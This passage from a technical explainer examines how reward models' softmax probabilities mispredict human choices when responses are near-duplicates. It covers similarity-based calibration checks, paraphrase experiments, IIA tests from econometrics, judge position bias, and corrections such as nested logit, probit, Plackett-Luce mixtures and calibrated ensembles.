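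The closest comparison with human votes is *CHARM* (2025), which uses Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena. These ratings imply how often people should prefer one language model's answers to another's, with a difference of 100 points, for example, corresponding to a 64% win rate. *CHARM* compares these expected win rates with those implied by a reward model's scores. It finds that reward models overvalue some language models, and that a correction based on the ratings brings the two sets of win rates closer together, even for language models not used in the correction.

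These win rates are averages over many prompts, so a reward model could give the right overall win rate for two language models while being overconfident on half of the prompts and underconfident on the rest. Agreement with Elo ratings is therefore a useful check for bias towards particular language models, but a weak test of the probabilities for individual responses.

Data for a more direct test of pairs already exist. The benchmark that Frick and colleagues (2024) released in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* includes individual human votes from Chatbot Arena. A developer could score both responses in each comparison, convert the scores to probabilities with Bradley-Terry, and compare these with the votes using the method above. Across 17 reward models that Malik and colleagues trained, accuracy on this set has a correlation of 0.89 with accuracy on *RewardBench 2*. Accuracy on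 *RewardBench 2* is therefore a reasonable guide to which reward models agree with people more often, but it doesn't show whether their probabilities are too high or too low.

First choices are harder to test, because the human votes in that benchmark are all between two responses. No one seems to have published a measurement of whether a reward model's softmax probabilities match people's choices from three or more responses. For such a test, annotators would have to see the whole set at once. About 400 votes per bin are enough to measure a frequency of 50% to within 5 percentage points, so a few thousand prompts with one vote each would give useful results for sets of four.

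## Finding out whether similarity causes the errors

### Why an overall calibration score can miss the problem

Suppose a reward model gives equal scores to the three responses for each of 1,200 prompts. Two responses are near-duplicates and the third is distinct. Half of people prefer the distinct response and a quarter prefer each near-duplicate, but the softmax gives every response a probability of 1/3. One person picks a favourite for each prompt.

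| Responses | Predictions | Average prediction | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,600 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Distinct | 1,200 | 0.333 | 0.50 |
| Near-duplicates | 2,400 | 0.333 | 0.25 |

The expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap between predictions and observed frequencies, is zero because all the predictions fall in one bin, where the errors cancel. Probabilities and true shares both sum to 1 for every prompt, so underestimating the distinct response means overestimating the others by the same total. If the scores are unequal, the responses may fall in different bins, and the errors then cancel only partly.

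A developer wouldn't notice the problem from the log loss either. It is 1.10 in this example, and the correct probabilities would give 1.04, but a developer who doesn't know the second figure has no reason to be suspicious.

*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) reports a similar pattern in jev-1.13.0, a model that takes a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. When both of the original options were plausible, adding a third typically multiplied or divided the odds between them by 1.2 to 1.7, but overall accuracy and calibration hardly changed.

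### Calibration by similarity

The remedy is to check calibration separately for responses that are similar to the rest of their set and responses that aren't, as in the last two rows of the table, and to report the two groups side by side instead of averaging them. In the earlier example with one distinct response and fifteen rewordings, the distinct response has a predicted probability of 0.06 and a true share of 0.50, but the weighted average gap is only 0.055 because that response is one of sixteen predictions.

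A response's similarity to the rest should be measured as its average similarity to the other responses, not its similarity to the nearest one. Suppose eight responses include three wordings of one answer and five of another, and the two answers are equally popular. The softmax gives each response 0.125, while the true shares are 0.167 for each of the three and 0.10 for each of the five. Every response has a near-duplicate, so grouping by nearest neighbour puts all eight together and the errors cancel again. Average similarity separates them, because each response in the smaller group matches two of the seven others, while each response in the larger group matches four.

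Comparing responses within a set also makes sense. If all sixteen answers to a factual question are alike, each has a high average similarity, but the softmax may be right about all of them. A simple approach is to find the most distinct response in each set and compare its predicted probability with how often people choose it.

If people choose the most distinct response more often than predicted, the cause may be similarity among the other responses, or the reward model may underrate unusual responses. Comparing the responses in pairs can help distinguish these explanations. If the distinct response also beats the others in pairs more often than Bradley-Terry predicts, its score is too low. If the predictions are calibrated for pairs and wrong only for larger sets, similarity is a more likely cause.

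### Ways to measure similarity

| Measure | What it wrongly treats as similar | What it wrongly treats as different |
|---|---|---|
| Shared wording | A sentence and its negation | Paraphrases |
| Distance between embeddings | Different answers on the same topic | Some paraphrases |
| Same final answer | A one-line answer and a full explanation | Two poems that appeal to the same people |
| People split evenly between the two | Responses that appeal to different people | A response and a copy with one error corrected |

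An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and texts with similar meanings usually have embeddings that are close together. Developers can calculate embeddings for thousands of responses with little computation, but embeddings aren't always a reliable measure of similarity. Rajput and colleagues used them to check 2,500 paraphrases of wrong answers, and 69 were closer to the right answer than to the wrong answer they paraphrased.

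Comparing final answers works well when people care only about correctness. In the Oppenheimer example, however, every response has the same final answer, "no", and people still disagree about whether they want a short response or an informative one.

People may split evenly between two responses because the responses are interchangeable or because people disagree, as they do about "dog" and "cat". A "no difference" option would separate indifference from disagreement. But for the softmax, it matters whether the same people like both responses. We can test this by asking each person to compare B with A and B′ with A. Everyone gives the same answer twice if B and B′ are duplicates, but only two thirds of people do if the three responses are equally popular and unrelated.

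These answers also predict A's share in the larger set {A, B, B′}. If people have consistent rankings, that share equals the proportion who chose A in both pairs. People may remember their first answer and repeat it, though, so the two questions should be asked far apart.

### The added-paraphrase experiment

The most direct test is to add a near-duplicate response and measure how people's choices change. Given two responses A and B, the experimenter writes a paraphrase of B, B′, and randomly assigns people to choose from {A, B}, {A, B′} or {A, B, B′}.

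The set {A, B′} shows whether the paraphrase, B′, is as popular as the original, B. If B′ were better than B, adding it would reduce A's share even if similarity had no effect.

The table shows the predictions for the set of three if people split evenly in both pairs. The middle row uses the model with correlated normal noise from "What similarity between responses does to the probabilities". The last two columns show how the log-odds change from zero, their value in the pairs.

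| | Share of A | Share of B and B′ each | Change in log-odds of A against B | Change in log-odds of A against B and B′ together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IIA | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | −0.69 |
| Partial substitution (ρ = 0.8) | 0.428 | 0.286 | +0.40 | −0.29 |
| Full substitution | 0.500 | 0.250 | +0.69 | 0 |

When a third response is added, IIA predicts that the odds of A against B stay the same, while full substitution predicts that A's share stays the same. If the pairs are unevenly split, with 60% of people choosing A in each, IIA predicts that 43% will choose A from the set of three, and full substitution predicts 60%.

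Rajput and colleagues ran a version of this experiment on jev-1.13.0. They started with two labels for a text, the correct one and the strongest wrong one, then added a paraphrase of the wrong label. The average probability of the correct label fell only from 0.656 to 0.640, whereas IIA predicts a fall to about 0.49. But the paraphrase got only a third, rather than half, of the two wrong labels' combined probability. The log-odds of the correct label against the original wrong one rose by 0.37, about half of what full substitution predicts.

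They also tested a local model, Kev-4B, which scores each option independently and then normalizes the scores, much like a standard reward model with a softmax. As IIA requires, its odds barely changed, and the paraphrase took a lot of probability from the correct label.

The experiment needs a control set {A, B, C}, where C is unrelated to both A and B. If adding C changes the odds of A against B as much as adding B′ does, similarity doesn't explain the change. With jev-1.13.0, adding an unrelated news topic raised the average log-odds of the correct label by only 0.05, so most of the increase from the paraphrase was specific to similar options.

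### How many choices the experiment needs

To distinguish a share p₀ under IIA from a different true share p₁, the number of choices needed is approximately

n = ( 1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁)) )² / (p₁ − p₀)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of wrongly rejecting IIA to 5% in a two-sided test. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For p₀ = 1/3 and p₁ = 1/2, the result is about 65.

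| True share of A in the set of three | Choices needed if the pair probabilities are known | Choices needed from each of the three sets if they aren't |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (exact duplicates) | 65 | 95 |
| 0.43 (ρ = 0.8) | 200 | 290 |
| 0.385 (ρ = 0.5) | 670 | 960 |
| 0.356 (log-odds change of 0.10) | 3,500 | 5,000 |

The last column is more realistic, because the IIA prediction of 1/3 depends on pair probabilities that developers have to estimate. The last row is for an effect as large as the average that Bakshi and colleagues found with language models as judges. A small experiment can therefore rule out full substitution but not a weak effect.

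Pooling choices from many prompts can create a false similarity effect. Suppose 90% of people choose A in both pairs on half of the prompts, and 10% do on the other half. A's average share in the pairs is then 50%. If people satisfy IIA on every prompt, A's share in the set of three is 81.8% on the first half and 5.3% on the second, for an average of 43.5%. A developer who pooled the prompts and expected 33.3% would wrongly conclude that there was substantial substitution.

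The solution is to calculate the change in odds separately for each prompt and then average the changes. Ten prompts with 30 choices from each set would do better than 300 prompts with one choice each. Even 30 choices give only rough odds for a prompt, so it's best to pick prompts where people are fairly evenly split.

Random variation also makes the typical size of the changes look too large, because a change in either direction counts as positive when we ignore its sign. Rajput and colleagues ran every list twice to measure this variation and subtracted it from the squared changes. With human choices, keeping the signs when averaging the changes avoids most of the problem.

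### Attraction and compromise effects

People's choices can violate IIA for reasons unrelated to substitution. Rajput and colleagues mention two known effects from consumer research. One is the attraction effect, described earlier, in which adding an inferior copy of an option makes people more likely to choose the original. The other is the compromise effect, in which people choose an option more often because it has become the middle one. For example, more people might choose a 300-word answer over a 100-word answer once a 900-word answer is also available.

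Both effects can move the odds in the opposite direction from substitution. Suppose A and B each get 50% in a pair. After a clumsy copy of B is added, A gets 42%, B gets 55% and the copy gets 3%. The log-odds of A against B fall by 0.27, whereas IIA predicts no change and substitution predicts a rise. B's share also increases, which can't happen in any random utility model.

The two kinds of effect can also cancel, so constant odds don't prove that IIA holds. A slightly worse paraphrase might take some choices from B but make B look better to everyone else, which would leave the odds of A against B unchanged. To reduce this risk, B′ should be as good as B. If people choose B over B′ much more than half the time, the paraphrase isn't suitable. The compromise effect is easier to avoid, because a faithful paraphrase has about the same length and style as the original.

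### Language models as judges

Developers often replace annotators with language models, which can choose a response because of its position. In *OSCAR*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed 18 such judges the same pairs of responses in both orders. One judge, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, picked the first response more than 99% of the time.

A bias toward the first response can hide substitution completely. If the order is random, a judge that always picks the first response chooses A half the time in pairs and a third of the time in sets of three. This judge ignores the content of the responses, yet its choices match the shares that IIA predicts for equally scored responses.

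Averaging over both orders removes the preference for the first position, but it still leaves the judge's choice rates closer to 50% than they would be without the bias. Suppose a judge picks the first of two equally good responses 90% of the time. Without this bias, it would pick the better response 73% of the time when the scores differ by 1. The bias adds log 9 to the log-odds when the better response is first and subtracts log 9 when it is second, so the judge picks it 96% of the time in one order and 23% in the other, an average of 60%. A correctly scaled reward model would predict 73% and look overconfident compared with this judge.

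Liu and colleagues prove that when quality differences are small, averaging multiplies the judge's apparent sensitivity to quality by about 1 − D². D is how much more often the judge picks the first of two equally good responses than the second. In the example, D is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the judge appears only 36% as sensitive as it is. Recording the order and including a position effect for each judge in the statistical model corrects this. On four datasets, this correction reduced log loss on new data by 14% to 23%.

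Sets of three responses need to be tested in all six orders, because the effect of a paraphrase can depend on its position. In the experiment with jev-1.13.0, the paraphrase raised the log-odds of the correct label by 0.57 when it came first and by 0.36 when it came last.

Language models also violate IIA, in ways that may not match human behaviour. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested several models on six conditions from rational choice theory, and the results were weakest for IIA. *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking* (2024) compared models' rankings of four options with their rankings of three. Removing the correct answer significantly changed how the models ordered the remaining options, and removing an incorrect one had a smaller but noticeable effect. A test that uses a language model as the judge is therefore mainly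 evidence about that judge.

### Wrongly scaled scores and different annotators

Scores on the wrong scale can produce the same pattern as substitution. Suppose a distinct response scores 0 and two others score 1 each, but the correct scores are only a third as large. The softmax gives the distinct response a probability of 0.16, while its true share is 0.26, even though people's choices satisfy IIA.

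A wrong scale also causes errors on pairs, so developers should correct the scale on pairs before they test larger sets. Sets with equal scores are an even cleaner test, because rescaling doesn't affect them.

If experts choose from the pairs and crowdworkers choose from the sets of three, a difference in taste could look like an effect of the added response. Assigning annotators at random to pairs or sets of three prevents this, but annotators who guess are still a problem. If 30% of annotators guess and the rest treat B and B′ as exact duplicates, A's share in the set of three is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.333 = 0.45, which looks like partial substitution.

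However, stable differences in taste between people who prefer A and people who prefer both B and B′ cause the error that the experiment is meant to find.

### The Hausman-McFadden test

Economists usually test IIA on existing choice data, without running an experiment. *Specification Tests for the Multinomial Logit Model* (Hausman and McFadden, 1981; published in *Econometrica* in 1984) proposed what became the most common method. If IIA holds, removing an option should not change the relative appeal of the others. A model fitted to the full set should therefore have about the same coefficients as one fitted only to people who chose one of the remaining options.

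For a reward model, we can multiply the scores r(i) by a single coefficient θ and test whether people choose response i with probability proportional to e^(θ r(i)). Suppose 1,000 people choose among response B, its slightly worse near-duplicate B′, and a distinct response A. The reward model scores B at 1 and the others at 0. Of the 1,000 people, 450 choose B, 200 choose B′ and 350 choose A.

1. Fit θ to all 1,000 choices. The estimate is log(2 × 450/550) = 0.49, with a variance of 0.0040.
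2. Remove A and the 350 people who chose it, then fit θ again. The estimate is now log(450/200) = 0.81, with a variance of 0.0072.
3. Divide the squared difference between the estimates by the difference between their variances. This gives T = (0.81 − 0.49)² / (0.0072 − 0.0040), or about 32.
4. Compare T with a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. Under IIA, T would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time, so the test rejects IIA.

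Step 3 subtracts the variances because the first estimate uses all the data in the most efficient way. The second is, in effect, the first plus some unrelated noise, and the variance of that noise is the difference between the two variances. With several coefficients, the formula becomes

T = (θ_sub − θ_full)ᵀ [V_sub − V_full]⁻¹ (θ_sub − θ_full)

Here θ_full and θ_sub are the lists of coefficients from the two fits, and V_full and V_sub are their covariance matrices. The degrees of freedom normally equal the number of coefficients compared.

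Hausman and McFadden applied the test to 1,408 households that had an electric clothes dryer, a gas dryer or neither. When they removed the households without a dryer, the estimated effect of running costs almost tripled. T was 20.9 with six degrees of freedom, so the test clearly rejected IIA. They warned that the test can also reject IIA when the model has the wrong explanatory variables. A reward model that ignores people's preference for short answers could therefore fail the test even if people's choices satisfy IIA.

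The test can also miss a severe violation. Suppose 500 people choose a distinct response with a score of 1, and 250 choose each of two exact duplicates with scores of 0. Both estimates of θ are log 2, so T is zero. Yet if people would split evenly between the distinct response and either duplicate when shown only those two, the duplicates are full substitutes for each other. The estimates of θ already include the effect of the duplication, so detecting it requires choices from a different set.

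### How reliable the test is

*Testing for IIA with the Hausman-McFadden Test* (Vijverberg, 2011) reviewed 276 studies that used the test. Of the test statistics they reported, 16.2% were negative, although a chi-square variable can never be. This happens because researchers usually estimate the two variances in step 3 in inconsistent ways, so the difference can have the wrong sign. Most of the studies treated a negative value as support for IIA.

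In Vijverberg's simulations, the usual version of the test often failed to detect strong similarity. In one case with 1,000 observations and a correlation of 0.75 between two options, it detected the violation only 7.4% of the time. A corrected version, which calculates both variances from the full model, performed better overall but still had low power in many of the small samples.

The usual version of the test also produces false alarms. Fok and Paap (2019), in *New Misspecification Tests for Multinomial Logit Models*, simulated choices that satisfied IIA and applied the test at the 5% level. It rejected IIA 15% of the time with 1,000 observations and 8% with 10,000. Cheng and Long (2007), in *Testing for IIA in the Multinomial Logit Model*, also ran simulations and concluded that tests of this kind are unsatisfactory for applied work. They note that such tests often reject IIA for options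 that seem distinct and fail to reject it for close substitutes.

Fok and Paap propose a better test based on pairs of options. Under IIA, among people who chose either of two options, the split between the two should follow the ordinary formula for a pair, whatever else was available. The test checks whether one set of coefficients fits all the pairs at once. Its false alarm rate was close to 5% at every sample size. With 400 simulated choices from a nested logit model, it detected the violation of IIA 64% of the time, compared with 10% for the Hausman-McFadden test after correction for false alarms.

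These tests suit developers who already have data on many choices from larger sets of responses. The added-paraphrase experiment is easier to interpret because it doesn't require a correct model of why people prefer one response to another.

### Data on language-model responses

No one seems to have published this experiment with people choosing among language-model responses. The closest studies, by Xu and colleagues and by Bakshi and colleagues, used language models instead of human annotators. The human votes from Chatbot Arena are all between two responses, so they don't show how adding a third would affect people's choices.

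Xu and colleagues mention that suitable data might come from companies that use language models to suggest several replies to a human agent, such as a customer support worker, who picks one or writes their own. These companies may already have records of many choices from sets of three or more replies. They could run the experiment during ordinary work by adding a paraphrase of one suggestion to randomly chosen sets. However, the agents would be choosing for their customers, so the results might not apply to people who choose answers for themselves.

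## Correcting the probabilities

Developers can correct a reward model's probabilities by changing the formula that turns scores into probabilities, or by changing how they train the model. Thies and colleagues left correction methods to future work. Several of the formulas below come from economics, where researchers developed them for choices between products or ways of travelling, and there is little evidence yet on how well they work for language-model responses. The example with "dog", "cat" and "feline" is a useful check because we know the right probabilities. Half of people choose "dog" and a quarter choose each of the other two, while the softmax gives each message 1/3.

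### Temperature scaling

The simplest correction divides every score by a constant T, the temperature:

P(i from S) = e^(r(i)/T) / Σ e^(r(j)/T), summing over every j in S

Temperatures above 1 bring the probabilities closer together and temperatures below 1 spread them further apart, but the order of the responses stays the same. Developers choose the temperature that gives the lowest log loss on comparisons they left out of training. In the earlier example with 300 held-out comparisons, the best temperature for the tripled scores is about 3, which brings the log loss back down from 0.800 to 0.637.

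T is a single number, so estimating it doesn't take much data. Even so, those 300 comparisons give a 95% interval from about 2.2 to 4.7. With 3,000 similar comparisons, the interval would narrow to between 2.7 and 3.4.

Temperature scaling corrects general overconfidence or underconfidence, but it can't correct the probabilities of near-duplicates. "Dog", "cat" and "feline" have equal scores, so they get 1/3 each at any temperature.

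It is safer to fit the temperature T on pairs, because fitting it on sets that contain duplicates can make the probabilities worse for other sets. Suppose 73% of people choose B over A, so B scores 1 and A scores 0. If we add an exact duplicate of B, the share of people who choose A stays at 27%, but the softmax lowers its prediction to 16%. A temperature of 3.3 corrects this set, but it also lowers B's predicted chance against A in a pair from 73% to 58%. If A had scored 1 and both copies of B had scored 0, the set would have needed a temperature of 0.59 instead.

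### Learning how strong each preference is

Temperature scaling changes all score differences by the same factor. If a reward model exaggerates some differences and understates others, it needs better training data. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, use signs of how strongly annotators prefer one response, such as how quickly they decide:

1. Put comparisons into groups within which the signal means roughly the same thing, for example one group per annotator. (A slow reader may take longer over an easy choice than a fast reader takes over a hard one.)
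2. Within each group, rank the comparisons from the fastest decision to the slowest.
3. Add an artificial item with a strength of 0 at the bottom of the ranking.
4. Train the reward model to reproduce this ranking with the Plackett-Luce formula, where the strength of a comparison is r(chosen) − r(rejected).

The artificial item penalizes the model for scoring a rejected response above the chosen one. If a group contains only one comparison, the loss equals the Bradley-Terry loss, so developers can mix comparisons that have response times with others that don't.

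In tests on artificial data with simulated response times, the method matched ordinary Bradley-Terry training using 61% to 83% of the data. Kaufmann and colleagues also report improvements on language-model preferences, using agreement between annotators as the signal.

One measure of success is the correlation between the true and predicted sizes of utility differences. Tripling every predicted score leaves this correlation unchanged, so a model can do well on it and still be badly overconfident. Developers would still need to check the temperature.

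The method also keeps one score per response, so the softmax still has the same problem with duplicates. It could even make the bicycle problem worse. People decide quickly between a bicycle and the same bicycle with a bell, so the method would assign them very different values. The bicycle with the bell would then also get much higher odds against the pony.

### Grouping near-duplicates

A more direct remedy is to put near-duplicates into groups, choose between the groups, and then choose within the winning group:

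P(i) = P(group containing i) × P(i within the group)

A softmax can give both the probability of each group and the probability of each response within its group, where a group's score is that of its best member. If "cat", "feline" and "dog" have equal scores and the first two are grouped together, "dog" correctly gets 1/2 and the others get 1/4 each. If the reward model is already calibrated on pairs, this method requires a rule for grouping responses but no new choice data.

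Grouping responses by a wrong rule can do more harm than not grouping them. For example, an embedding might place "dog" closer to "cat" than to "feline" because people use the two common words in similar sentences.

| Groups | "dog" | "cat" | "feline" | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (softmax) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.10 |
| "cat" with "feline" | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.04 |
| "dog" with "cat" | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.21 |

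Grouping unrelated responses also makes the probabilities less accurate. If three poems are equally popular and people's reactions to them are unrelated, each has a true share of 1/3, as the softmax predicts. Grouping two of them raises the log loss by 0.057, almost as much as correctly grouping "cat" and "feline" lowers it (0.059).

Partial similarity is harder to handle by grouping because a response is either in a group or not. In the earlier case of one distinct response and fifteen similar ones whose noise is normal and correlated, grouping the fifteen gives the distinct response a probability of 0.50. If the correlation is 0.8, its true share is about 0.28, and grouping has a lower log loss than the softmax (2.64 against 2.77). But if the correlation is 0.5, its true share is about 0.17, and grouping has a higher log loss than the softmax (2.94 against 2.77).

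A rule that joins every pair of responses above some level of similarity can also group two responses that have little in common, because each resembles a third. The best way to set that level is to try several and compare the log loss on people's choices from whole sets.

### Nested logit

Nested logit also uses groups, but has a parameter λ for how similar their members are. At λ = 1 the groups make no difference, and as λ approaches 0 their members become perfect substitutes. Each group g has a total value

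V(g) = ( Σ e^(r(j)/λ) )^λ, summing over every j in g

The probability of choosing response i from group g is then

P(i) = [ V(g) / Σ V(h) ] × [ e^(r(i)/λ) / Σ e^(r(j)/λ) ]

The first fraction compares g with all the groups, and the second compares i with the members of g. A group with one response has value e^r, as in the softmax.

The responses "dog", "cat" and "feline" all have a score of 0. "Dog" has value 1, and the group containing "cat" and "feline" has value 2^λ, so the probability of "dog" is 1/(1 + 2^λ). If that group had fifteen similar responses instead of two, the probability of "dog" would be 1/(1 + 15^λ).

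| λ | "dog" | "cat" and "feline", each | Distinct response out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| Close to 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The formula also shows why it made sense to give a group the score of its best member. If B scores 1 and a clumsy copy scores −1, averaging would give the group a score of 0, but the copy shouldn't make people less interested in B's answer. With λ close to 0, V(g) is almost exactly e^1, the value B would have alone.

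Nested logit can also correct pairwise probabilities. In the earlier example with A, a revised version A′ and an unrelated response B, Bradley-Terry couldn't match all three pairwise rates (67% for A′ over A, 56% for A′ over B and 50% for A over B). Nested logit matches them when A and B score 0, A′ scores 0.23, and λ is 0.31 for the group containing A and A′. It then predicts that 41% of people will choose B from all three responses, close to the 42% given by the correlated normal model behind the example. A softmax that scores A′ 0.72 above A, to match their direct comparison, would give B only 25%.

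Developers have to fit the scores and λ together to get this result. A reward model trained with the ordinary loss has already learned a difference of 0.72 between A′ and A. Nested logit would divide this difference by 0.31 again and predict that 91% of people prefer A′.

Pairs can determine λ here because A′ is better than A. If the responses are equally good, estimating λ requires choices from larger sets. With three responses and a true λ of 0.5, estimating λ to within 0.1 takes about 3,300 choices. With sixteen responses, one of them distinct, it takes about 320, but annotators have to read all sixteen each time.

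A λ that fits sets of one size may not fit sets of another. If the noise in people's judgments is normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.8 between similar responses, a λ of 0.42 gives the right probability for sets of three. For sets of sixteen, the same λ gives the distinct response a probability of 0.24, when its true share is 0.28. This is still much closer than the softmax's 0.06.

In basic nested logit, each response belongs to only one group, which is a problem when a long response covers two points and two shorter ones cover one point each. An alternative without groups is to divide each response's weight by a measure of how crowded its neighbourhood is:

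P(i) is proportional to e^r(i) / N(i)^γ

N(i) is the sum of response i's similarities to every response in the set, including itself, with each similarity measured from 0 to 1. Transport researchers use a similar formula, path-size logit, for routes that share roads. For exact duplicates with equal scores, the correction gives the same probabilities as nested logit with λ = 1 − γ. When the set has only two responses, the correction doesn't change their odds, so it can't fix the pairwise errors that nested logit can.

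### Correlated probit

The model with correlated normal noise from "What similarity between responses does to the probabilities" is a simple probit model. It gives "dog" a probability of 0.43 when the correlation between the other two responses is 0.8. In a full probit model, each pair of responses can have its own correlation.

Probit can handle a response that is similar to two unrelated responses, whereas any grouping would have to treat it as similar to only one of them. Suppose response M has a correlation of 0.5 with each of two responses that are uncorrelated with each other, and all three are equally good on average. The differences between M's utility and each of the others are then uncorrelated, so the probability that M beats both is 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.25. The other two each have a 0.375 probability of being best.

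No simple formula exists for larger sets with arbitrary correlations, but a computer can simulate the choices. It draws a utility for every response, records which is highest, and repeats this many times. With 10,000 draws, an estimated probability near 0.5 is accurate to within about 0.01. This takes little time compared with running the reward model, though fitting the correlations is slower because the simulation must run again at each step of the fit.

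The larger difficulty is the number of correlations. A set of sixteen responses has 119 separate quantities to estimate in the noise alone, and a new prompt comes with sixteen new responses. Developers therefore have to predict the correlations from the text, for example with

ρ(i, j) = e^(−d(i, j)/ℓ)

where d is the distance between two embeddings and ℓ is a constant that they fit to people's choices. This reduces 119 unknowns to one, but it's only as good as the embedding. An embedding that places a sentence close to its negation would make the two nearly perfect substitutes. Fitting ℓ requires the same kinds of choices as fitting λ.

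### Mixed logit and mixtures of Plackett-Luce models

Mixed logit takes a different approach. It assumes that people have different scores for the same response, and averages the softmax over the population. If there are a limited number of types of people, this gives a mixture of softmaxes:

P(i from S) = Σ α(k) × e^r(k,i) / Σ e^r(k,j)

Here α(k) is the share of people of type k, and r(k,i) is their score for response i. A mixture of Plackett-Luce models does the same for whole rankings. *Efficient and Accurate Learning of Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (2023) recommends mixtures when a population contains groups whose preferences a single model can't fully capture.

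Suppose half of people score "dog" 3 and the other two messages 0, while the other half score "dog" 0 and the others 3. Each group satisfies IIA, but the mixture of the two doesn't.

| | "dog" against "cat" only | "dog" from all three | "cat" from all three | Odds of "dog" against "cat" from all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog lovers | 0.953 | 0.909 | 0.045 | 20 to 1 |
| Cat lovers | 0.047 | 0.024 | 0.488 | 1 to 20 |
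| Everyone | 0.500 | 0.467 | 0.267 | 1.75 to 1 |

Adding "feline" doesn't change the odds of "dog" over "cat" within either type, but it raises them from 1 to 1.75 for everyone together. The softmax denominator doesn't cancel in the combined odds because each type has its own. Adding "feline" nearly doubles the denominator for cat lovers, from 21.1 to 41.2, but hardly changes it for dog lovers (21.1 to 22.1), so "cat" loses many more choices than "dog".

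The mixture doesn't entirely remove the effect of duplicates, because each type still treats them as separate alternatives. With fifteen words for "cat", the probability of "dog" would fall to 0.29. The types would need more extreme scores to keep it close to 0.50.

Anonymous pairs don't give enough information about each person to estimate a mixture. In the example, people split evenly on all three pairs, so one type with equal scores would fit just as well as the two types, but would give "dog" a probability of 0.33 from the full set. *MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapts an earlier theorem on longer rankings. Different mixtures of k types can produce the same rankings unless each ranking has at least 2k responses, so two types need rankings of at least four responses and four types need at least eight.

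In one illustration, half of people rank four responses A, B, C, D and half rank them B, A, D, C. If annotators rank only three of the four, the results look the same as those from a population where half rank them A, B, D, C and half rank them B, A, C, D.

This matters less for calibration than for identifying the types, because both populations give the same probabilities for every set of three. A developer who only needs those probabilities can use either mixture, but predictions could be wrong for sets larger than those in the data.

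MoPLEx fits the mixture by repeating two steps. It calculates how likely each ranking is to come from each type, then retrains each type's model with the rankings weighted by those probabilities. In the pet example, someone who picks "dog" from all three is a dog lover with probability 0.909/(0.909 + 0.024) = 0.97. To make the rankings long enough, MoPLEx generates extra responses from the base language model and places them below those the annotators ranked. It also saves computation by running only some responses through the model and approximating the scores of the rest.

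Li and colleagues tested MoPLEx on two datasets, using a small language model, Qwen-3-0.6B. UltraFeedback has rankings of four responses by four criteria, such as honesty and helpfulness, and each criterion counts as a type. Persona has pairwise choices for twelve demographic profiles. The table compares MoPLEx with the best result from each other kind of method they tested.

| | UltraFeedback | Persona |
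|---|---|---|
| Types correctly identified, best mixture of Bradley-Terry models | 27.2% | 19.6% |
| Types correctly identified, MoPLEx | 70.9% | 57.1% |
| Pairs correctly ordered, best single model | 63.3% | 57.7% |
| Pairs correctly ordered, best mixture of Bradley-Terry models | 60.6% | 53.2% |
| Pairs correctly ordered, MoPLEx | 75.0% | 76.4% |

On UltraFeedback, accuracy on pairs fell to 65.5% with one type instead of four, and to 70.7% without the generated responses. On Persona, performance stopped improving at about 26 responses per ranking, close to the 24 that the theorem requires for twelve types.

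These all measure accuracy within types. For a new user whose type is unknown, the prediction is the average over all the types, and the main experiments don't test whether that average is calibrated. The generated responses could also bias the prediction. Li and colleagues found that more than 81% of them scored below the existing responses, so the assumption that they rank last is often but not always right. Training on that assumption teaches the model that samples from the base model always lose, which could make it underestimate similar responses later.

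The guarantee also requires the generated responses to have different scores. The researchers sampled at a high temperature to get varied responses, because near-duplicates would add little information.

### Ensembles that match annotators' votes

Halpern and colleagues, in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, use an ensemble of several reward models to represent people's different opinions. (Ensembles can also measure a reward model's own errors, as "Using the scores to choose among samples" explains.) The predicted share of people who prefer A to B is the total weight of the members that score A higher:

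P(A over B) = Σ α(k) × 1[ r(k,A) > r(k,B) ]

The ensemble's predicted probability that people prefer A is the total weight of the members that score A higher. If 70% of people prefer A, two members can match this exactly when the one that favours A has a weight of 0.7 and the one that favours B has a weight of 0.3. The researchers prove that a number of members at most proportional to 1/ε is enough to reach an average squared error of ε, however many annotators there are. Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble can be computationally intractable even for a single prompt, so they approximate one by training each new member on the errors that the previous ones left, then adjusting all the weights.

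Training on the share of votes rather than the majority's choice requires several votes on every pair. The four datasets used had between 3.5 and 10 annotators per pair on average, although one used scores from models in place of annotators. Ensembles of two to four models beat the best possible single model in many cases, and the improvement levelled off at around six.

The single model in this comparison always predicts the majority's choice with certainty. On a pair where people split 70–30, its squared error is at least 0.3² = 0.09. A Bradley-Terry model that predicts 0.70 has zero error, so the result doesn't show that ensembles are better calibrated than an ordinary reward model with a well-chosen temperature.

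An ensemble can represent choices from larger sets, since we can count how often each response is a member's favourite. But pairs don't determine these counts. Every ensemble in this table splits evenly on all three pairs of messages:

| Equally weighted members | "dog" first | "cat" first | "feline" first |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog > cat > feline; feline > cat > dog | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| All six possible rankings | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
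| The four rankings with "cat" next to "feline" | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

All three ensembles are perfectly calibrated on pairs, but only the last gives the right probabilities for the full set. The first has the fewest members, so preferring small ensembles could mean choosing one that gives the wrong probabilities. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that choices from larger sets can't be inferred from pairs, and suggest collecting rankings or favourites from those sets instead.

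### Clone-robust training

Near-duplicates in the training data can also change the scores themselves, as in the colour example, where three wordings of "green" increased red's lead over blue. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, propose a training method that prevents this.

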